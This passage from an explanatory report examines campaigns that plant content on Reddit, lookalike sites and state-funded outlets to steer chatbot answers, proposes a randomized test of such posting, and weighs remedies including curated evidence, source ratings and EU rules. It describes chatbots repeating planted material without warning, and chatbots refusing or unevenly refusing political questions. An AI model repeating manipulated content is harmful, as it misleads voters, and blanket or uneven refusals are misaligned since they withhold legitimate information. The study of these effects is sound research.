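Both Israeli projects became public through filings required by American disclosure rules. A government that used its own staff abroad, or contractors who failed to register, would leave no such filings, so they can't show whether Israel does more of this than other governments.

### Peptide sellers on Reddit

The clearest case of coordinated posting aimed at AI answers is commercial. In late May 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit forum about supplements and experimental treatments, stopped accepting standalone posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. Peptides are short chains of amino acids, and companies sell some of them on a grey market for health or fitness. The forum has roughly 830,000 members, according to PYMNTS's *Fake Reddit Posts Are Hijacking What AI Tells You*.

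The moderators wrote that "companies are using us for AEO", as quoted in 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*. AEO (answer-engine optimisation) is another name for generative engine optimisation. PPC Land's *Peptide brands are gaming Reddit to steer ChatGPT and Google answers* (2026) points out that the moderators objected to the companies' coordinated posts, not to peptides as a subject.

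A moderator later gave 404 Media an example. Someone posted screenshots from an app called PepPal and asked for advice about high cholesterol. Once the thread had comments, the poster added a link to the app and wrote that people kept asking for it. The moderator believed the app's makers had written the post and used bots to add a planned sequence of comments. If so, the post was a disguised advertisement, though the makers may have wanted to reach the forum's human readers as much as chatbots.

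Moderators can see suspicious posts and infer why companies write them, but none of this reporting measured whether chatbots' answers about peptides changed. Zhang and colleagues showed that similar text could work, but only by altering copies of pages before they reached the AI agent.

Political campaigns could use the same methods, and companies such as RedRover already advertise Reddit placements as a way to change AI results. Moderators might find political posts harder to police than posts praising a peptide app, because 50 accounts that repeat a party's slogan may belong to genuine supporters.

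### Open campaigning and hidden authors

Lloyd and the makers of the PepPal thread both wanted more people to find their material, but Lloyd published under his own name on his own site. For a candidate with almost no press coverage, a page like this fills a data void with information that voters want. But it is still campaign material, and a promise to help small businesses doesn't show that Lloyd would help them more than Lakins would. A chatbot that recommends him because of that promise is going beyond what the page supports.

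A campaign could follow CampSight's advice about Reddit openly, by having the candidate answer questions there under his own name. It could also have volunteers pose as undecided voters, which would deceive readers even if every fact the volunteers posted were true.

A chatbot's users may not learn who wrote the material it draws on, even when the publisher discloses this. Poulson found that the websites of nine Clock Tower X brands all disclosed in their footers that the firm distributed the material for the State of Israel. The firm also files its articles with the U.S. Department of Justice, which listed dozens of filings between May and August 2026. Hanover likewise says its funding prevents it from calling itself independent. But when Drop Site tested chatbots on PaxPoint, only some mentioned the link to Israel's government, according to NoonPost.

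Disclosure doesn't guarantee accuracy or balance either. According to Drop Site News, one Clock Tower X article claims that most journalists in Gaza had links to terrorist organisations, and another raises doubts about the Israeli military's killing of Hind Rajab, a five-year-old Palestinian girl. Hanover's content is less uniform. It often cites Israeli government sources, but one of its reports found only weak support for the idea, promoted by Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, that foreign funding of universities explains antisemitic incidents. Opposition research such as American Bridge's can be entirely accurate and still omit anything that would help the candidate it targets.

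### From posting to votes

For a campaign to win votes through chatbots, someone must publish material, a chatbot must retrieve it, the material must change the chatbot's answer, and that answer must affect how people vote. Intent matters when judging the campaign, but material can also influence votes unintentionally. Many of the links in chatbots' voting advice went to the Japanese Communist Party's website, which carries its newspaper Akahata, though nothing suggests that the party wrote the material for chatbots.

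| Case | Intent to influence AI | Published | Retrieved | Changed the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lloyd's Q&A | Yes | Yes | Probably | Probably, but without a comparison |
| Caucus AI's Wikipedia test | Yes, as an experiment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| American Bridge's research | Yes | Yes | Not reported | Not reported |
| Clock Tower X's sites | Yes, in the contract | Yes | In some tests | Not shown |
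| Hanover's reports | Inferred | Yes | In some tests | Not shown |
| Peptide posts on Reddit | Yes, according to moderators | Yes | Not shown | Not shown |
| Reform UK's Facebook comments | Not shown | Yes, according to Peec AI | Not shown | Not shown |

None of these cases shows that coordinated political posting on social media changed chatbots' answers. The best evidence of changed answers comes from a campaign website and a Wikipedia edit, while the clearest coordinated posting came from companies selling health products. Reform's comments are political and appeared on social media, but nobody has shown that a chatbot retrieved them. None of the cases includes evidence about votes.

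Israel's foreign ministry also had a $600,000 contract with the American public relations firm SKDK, which planned a "bot army" to spread pro-Israel messages on TikTok, Instagram and YouTube. After reporters revealed the plan in September 2025, the firm denied carrying it out and ended the contract, according to Shaw. Shaw does not describe chatbots as a target, so the plan adds no evidence that such posts affect AI answers.

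### A test of coordinated posting

Researchers could test this with candidates who have had little written about them. Suppose 40 such candidates agree to take part. For each one, the researchers choose a fact that appears nowhere online, perhaps that Helen Varga of Millbrook once worked as an electrician. Real supporters then post it on Reddit and Facebook from their own accounts and disclose that they are working with the campaign.

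The candidates should start posting at different times, for instance in four randomly assigned groups of ten that begin in weeks two, four, six and eight. Until week eight, the candidates still waiting would serve as a comparison. Companies often change their systems without notice, as Google did when it replaced written election answers with links during the States United test. A change like that would affect every group at once, while an effect of the posts should appear in each group only after it starts posting.

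The researchers would ask several chatbots the same questions every day, before and after posting began, and repeat each question to measure ordinary variation. Some questions should be general ("Who is Helen Varga?") and others should concern the new fact. The effect is the change for candidates whose supporters have posted, minus the change for those still waiting:

effect = (posted after − posted before) − (waiting after − waiting before)

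Suppose the share of answers that describe a candidate's working life rises from 10% to 45% in the first group, and from 10% to 30% among those still waiting, perhaps because the local press has begun to cover the races. The effect of the posts would be 35 − 20 = 15 percentage points. A simple before-and-after comparison, like the one for Lloyd, would have put the effect at 35 points.

The number of candidates would limit the precision more than the number of questions. After week four, 20 candidates would have started and 20 would still be waiting. If the changes had a standard deviation of 20 points between candidates, the standard error would be

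20 × √(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 6.3 points

An effect of 15 points would then be about 2.4 standard errors from zero, which chance alone would rarely produce.

The researchers would also need to save every page that each search returned, including pages the answer didn't link to. They could then give the model the same pages again with the supporters' posts removed. NoonPost proposes a similar comparison for the Israeli sites, with each source available in one run and blocked in the other.

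One more comparison would separate the effect of coordination from that of a single post. One supporter would post the fact for half of the candidates in each group, and 50 would post it for the other half. If both halves got the same result, a single post filling a data void would be enough. None of the studies or reporting on these campaigns includes such a test, although one may exist elsewhere.

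An effect on votes would be much harder to detect. Evertune estimated that people send chatbots about 650,000 political prompts a week, according to NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems*. Those prompts are spread across national politics and thousands of local races, so few would be about a state legislative candidate such as Lloyd. Researchers could show randomly chosen voters an answer from before or after the posting and ask whom they would support. That would measure how persuasive the new answer was, but the researchers would also need to know how many voters in the district had asked a chatbot about the race.

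## Tests of remedies

Many campaigns that write for chatbots rely on search to find their pages. A developer can make this harder by choosing in advance which pages a model will read.

### Supplying selected evidence

In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on claims that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had rated between 2007 and October 2024. The models had to predict PolitiFact's rating of each claim on its six-label scale, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The researchers then repeated the test using software that searched a database of 24,451 summaries of PolitiFact's articles and gave the model the three, six or nine closest to each claim.

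The researchers scored the models by macro F1, which combines two measures for each label. For the label "False", precision is the share of the model's "False" ratings that match PolitiFact's, and recall is the share of PolitiFact's "False" ratings that the model found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose PolitiFact rated 40 claims "False", and a model gave that label to 50 claims, 30 of them correctly. For that label, its precision is 0.60, its recall is 0.75 and its F1 is 0.67. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all six labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. A near miss, such as "Mostly True" for "True", counts as an error, so a low score doesn't mean a model can't tell true claims from false ones.

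Without search or the database, the standard models scored about 0.1 to 0.3. Models built to reason at length before answering gained only 0.06 on average. With the database, the score of the best standard model, the November 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, rose from 0.27 to 0.90, according to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*. All 15 models date from July 2024 to March 2025, so current ones may well do better without help.

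However, each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and when the software supplied six summaries, the one about the claim in question was among them 98% of the time. A model could therefore score well by finding the right summary and copying the label. Doing so is useful when a voter asks about a claim that fact-checkers have already examined, but a high score doesn't show that the model can weigh evidence for itself. A harder test would supply the documents that PolitiFact's reporters worked from and leave out their conclusions.

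Ordinary web search produced most of the same improvement in GPT-4o, raising its score by 0.50, to about 0.77. This was partly because 46% of the answers linked to the PolitiFact article that rated the claim. Google's Gemini 2.0 models scored lower with search than without it and almost never showed a link.

NewsGuard rates nearly 99% of the sources that OpenAI's search models cited as generally credible, but the sources leaned left of centre overall. DeVerna and colleagues scored each site's leaning by who had shared its links on Twitter between 2011 and 2022, from −1 (only Democrats) to +1 (only Republicans). The scores therefore reflect a site's audience rather than its content. The most common score was −0.3, which is PolitiFact's score, but the sources still leaned left when the researchers excluded PolitiFact. They could not tell whether the lean came from the models, their search systems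 or a relationship between accuracy and political leaning among news outlets.

In a political dispute, someone has to choose the database. The study avoided this choice by treating PolitiFact's verdicts as correct, but a voter who distrusts PolitiFact could take the 0.90 as a measure of how faithfully GPT-4o repeats it. If AI companies chose the sources, they would have commercial interests to consider. A public regulator would have to judge outlets that report on its own government, and a panel of the main parties might agree to leave out reporting that embarrasses them all. A database could instead include several fact-checkers and show where they disagree, though more questions would then have no clear answer.

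NewsGuard already runs a chatbot that it says answers only from news sites the company rates as generally reliable. This should keep out the Pravda network and known partisan sites that imitate news outlets, but it would also exclude an honest new local site that NewsGuard has not rated yet.

The Stanford Cyber Policy Center points out that any such collection also needs constant work to cover new subjects and handle conflicting evidence. Such a collection would probably help least in data voids. PolitiFact's archive is unlikely to cover a first-time candidate like Helen Varga, and the study did not test breaking news.

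### Ratings next to the links

Source labels give readers information about the pages a chatbot cites, but they don't change which pages it uses. In May 2026, NewsGuard (2026) announced that its ratings now appeared in ChatGPT and Gemini responses. Only subscribers to its browser extension see the ratings, which include a score out of 100 beside each cited source. Russia's TASS agency, for example, gets 15 and a warning to proceed with "maximum caution".

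The announcement reports no test of whether the scores change what people click on or believe. Labels could be useful, since chatbots warned about planted content in only about a quarter of the answers that used it. But the extension can label only the links a chatbot shows, so readers would see no score for a lookalike that shaped an answer without appearing in it, as in the Millbrook example. A rating also covers a whole site, so an accurate TASS report gets the same low score as an invented one, and a mistake in a good newspaper gets a high score.

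Some people will object to a private company judging the press, especially one with a product to sell. NewsGuard says its journalists apply nine apolitical criteria. On Mozilla's page for the Firefox version of its extension, 128 of 247 reviewers gave it five stars and 93 gave it one star, though people who leave reviews aren't typical users and may have been rating its price or reliability. The extension also requires access to the user's data for all websites, which may put off people who discuss their politics with a chatbot.

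DeVerna and colleagues got similar results about the quality and leaning of cited sources when they used another set of ratings instead of NewsGuard's. This makes errors by NewsGuard less of a concern, but different raters could still share the same assumptions about what good journalism looks like.

### Official voting information

Voting rules are easier to curate than political arguments because the law determines the right answer. In 2024, OpenAI worked with the National Association of Secretaries of State to send people who asked ChatGPT where or how to vote to CanIVote.org (OpenAI, 2024). According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), by 20 October 2026 ChatGPT itself was providing information on registration, deadlines and polling places, with links to official sources. The data came from Democracy Works, an American non-profit that compiles it with state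 and local election officials. OpenAI also arranged for ChatGPT to show AP's vote counts after polls closed.

Google announced similar measures in September. *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (Richardson, 2026) lists state and local governments, Democracy Works and AP as data sources for AI Overviews, AI Mode and Gemini. In June, a quick test in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) had found that Google's default search still left out AI content on elections.

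Anthropic used a banner that sent Claude's users to TurboVote, a Democracy Works service, when they asked about registration, polling places, election dates or their ballot. The three companies therefore relied on one non-profit for much of their voting information. If Democracy Works missed a rule change, users of all three products could get the same wrong deadline, though a single correction could fix it everywhere.

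xAI had no clear election policy in June, according to Bernard, who also cites a report in the San Francisco Standard that Grok readily endorsed candidates. The company had acted on voting information before. In August 2024, X told Minnesota's election office that Grok would direct people who used election-related terms to vote.gov, a federal website, after several secretaries of state asked for changes (Minnesota Secretary of State's *Secretaries of State Welcome Changes to X’s AI Search Assistant* (2024)).

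OpenAI also set up an election "war room" in October 2026. Parks (2026) reports in *OpenAI starts election ‘war room’ to monitor products during midterm races* that it focused on keeping models from going rogue and users from breaking the company's terms. Neither task has much to do with the quality of the sources in an ordinary answer.

In *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), Anthropic reported a test of whether Claude looks for current information, using more than 200 questions about the midterms, each in three versions. Claude Opus 4.7 searched the web for 92% of them and Sonnet 4.6 for 95%. The company concluded that its users were "consistently routed to up-to-date information", but the test recorded only whether a search took place. In the accuracy check by de la Fuente and colleagues, less than two-thirds of Sonnet 4.6's routine English answers had passed.

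In a much larger test, commissioned by the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good, analysts examined 151,872 answers that seven AI services gave about 63 contested races in the weeks before the election. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports large differences between services and between answers in English and Spanish. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) reports that 14% of answers on voting logistics in October were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in ten for ChatGPT, one in four for Copilot and one in three for Claude.

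Anthropic replied that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used Claude's developer interface. The non-profit said it got comparable results on the web interface. ChatGPT's lower error rate could come from the Democracy Works data, a better model or a better search system. To find out, OpenAI would need to compare answers with and without the data, but its announcement reports no such comparison. Even accurate voting data wouldn't help a chatbot answer a question about Helen Varga's position on the data centre.

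### Refusing to answer

A company can also prevent wrong answers by having its chatbot decline political questions. AlgorithmWatch, a research organisation that studies automated systems, tested Google's Gemini before three German state elections in 2024. Gemini gave inaccurate answers through the developer connection 45% of the time for two of the elections and 60% for the third. The browser version was very effective at blocking election questions, so ordinary users would have seen few of these errors.

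When a chatbot refuses to answer political questions, people also miss the answers it would have got right. In a British experiment, the AI Security Institute found that people who looked up political issues with a chatbot learned about as much as those who used a search engine, so someone who gets a refusal and then does an ordinary search may lose little. Someone who gives up loses more, and so does a little-known candidate whom that voter would have read about.

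Refusals can also be uneven. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked models to write politically critical flyers and poems about different jurisdictions. On average, they refused 14% of requests about places that permit such criticism and 34% of those about places that restrict it (Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*). Writing a flyer is a different task from answering a voter, but refusals were also uneven in the Japanese experiment, where GPT-5 Mini refused right-leaning voters more often than left-leaning ones.

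OpenAI and Anthropic both count refusals against a model when they measure political bias. Bernard questions whether declining to discuss a subject is a sign of bias. A chatbot that refuses every question about candidates treats the parties equally in one sense, so a bias test should check whether refusals differ between parties as well as count them.

Tech Policy Press' *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly* argues for keeping the advice available while reducing its risks, which include bias, invented facts and influence from advertisers. OpenAI has banned political advertisements from its platform for this election cycle. A chatbot could also compare the candidates' positions without recommending a candidate, but it would still depend on finding good pages about each of them.

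### Opening newspapers to crawlers

For a local race, the best source may be a newspaper article that the chatbot can't read. If the Millbrook paper let search crawlers read its full text, a chatbot could use the paper's report on the August debate to correct the lookalike's story that Varga changed her mind. Access would probably matter less for national news, since a chatbot can usually get the same facts from another outlet. Miyazaki and Hall did not test whether opening Japan's newspapers to crawlers would change the voting advice there.

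Publishers have good reasons to block AI companies from their pages. Readers who get the facts from a summary may never visit the newspaper's site, see its advertisements or subscribe. The European think tank interface warns that Google is becoming a "one-stop shop" for information and that AI search threatens the finances of news organisations. If newspapers opened their pages and then had to cut reporters, chatbots would have more reporting to draw on at first but less in later elections.

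Google's control of ordinary search makes the decision harder. A research note by the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) describes a complaint that Google takes material for AI Overviews without paying publishers directly or letting them opt out. As in Japan, publishers say leaving AI Overviews would also make them less visible in ordinary search.

Davies and Cohen, in a submission on proposed British rules for Google, report broad support among academics and publishers for a right to opt out of its AI overviews. This would give publishers more control and more leverage to negotiate payment. But if many reputable papers opted out and their less careful competitors didn't, the overviews could get worse. Payment from AI companies for access would reduce that risk, though they have much more reason to pay a national newspaper than a local one in Millbrook. A local paper could open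 only its election coverage to them, for the last few weeks of a campaign, but it would be giving away some of its most valuable reporting.

### What EU law requires

On 31 August 2026, the EU put ChatGPT in the most strictly regulated group of services under its Digital Services Act (DSA), as a "very large online search engine". The group is for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had reported 159.1 million for ChatGPT's search function. The company has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The EU put Reddit in the equivalent group for platforms on the same day, so Reddit must also assess risks to elections, which could include planted comments.

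Article 34 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires these companies to assess "systemic risks" from the design, functioning and use of their services at least once a year, and before introducing functions likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The law also requires them to reduce the risks and undergo independent audits. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2023) sets out procedures for selecting an auditor, giving it access to information and choosing its methods.

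In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue that the risk assessment should cover how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources, and how this affects news publishers. They are less certain how the law treats chat without web search. OpenAI might have to assess it as a "related system" of the search function, but the Commission has not designated it separately. This matters because a model can give skewed political advice without searching, as several did in Japan.

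The EU's AI Act deals more directly with training by requiring developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used. Researchers could learn from the summary which large collections a model was trained on, but probably not whether a few hundred planted documents got through the filters. None of these duties under the two laws requires a chatbot to tell a voter who owns a site it cites.

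### What outside researchers can see

Article 40 of the DSA also gives researchers rights to data. Those vetted by regulators can request internal data to study systemic risks, and others can get data that is publicly accessible on the service's interface. For ChatGPT, this public data may be little more than the answers and links that users already see. To find pages that influenced an answer but were not linked in it, researchers would need search logs, which they would probably have to request through the vetting process.

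AlgorithmWatch has already made such a request to Google to find out whether Google's AI summaries are taking readers away from news sites. *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* describes the request as one of the first under the new rules. Similar access could let researchers check how often a partisan lookalike appears in search results about elections, and how often the model then uses it.

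Without access to company data, auditors often can't collect the answers that ordinary users get. In its German election study, AlgorithmWatch couldn't automate collection from the ChatGPT and Gemini apps because of technical limits set by the companies, so it used the companies' developer connections instead. Anthropic objected to the use of a developer connection in the October midterm test. A company can therefore restrict the most realistic method of testing and then object to the alternative.

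Answers also vary between users, and a fixed set of questions from a new account would miss much of this variation. Researchers at MIT are studying it, but they told Hsu (*Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*) that it was too early for firm conclusions about bias or accuracy. Data from real conversations would help, but political questions can reveal a lot about the people who ask them. The EU's rules concern risks within the EU, so they give researchers no clear right to data about a primary in Missouri.
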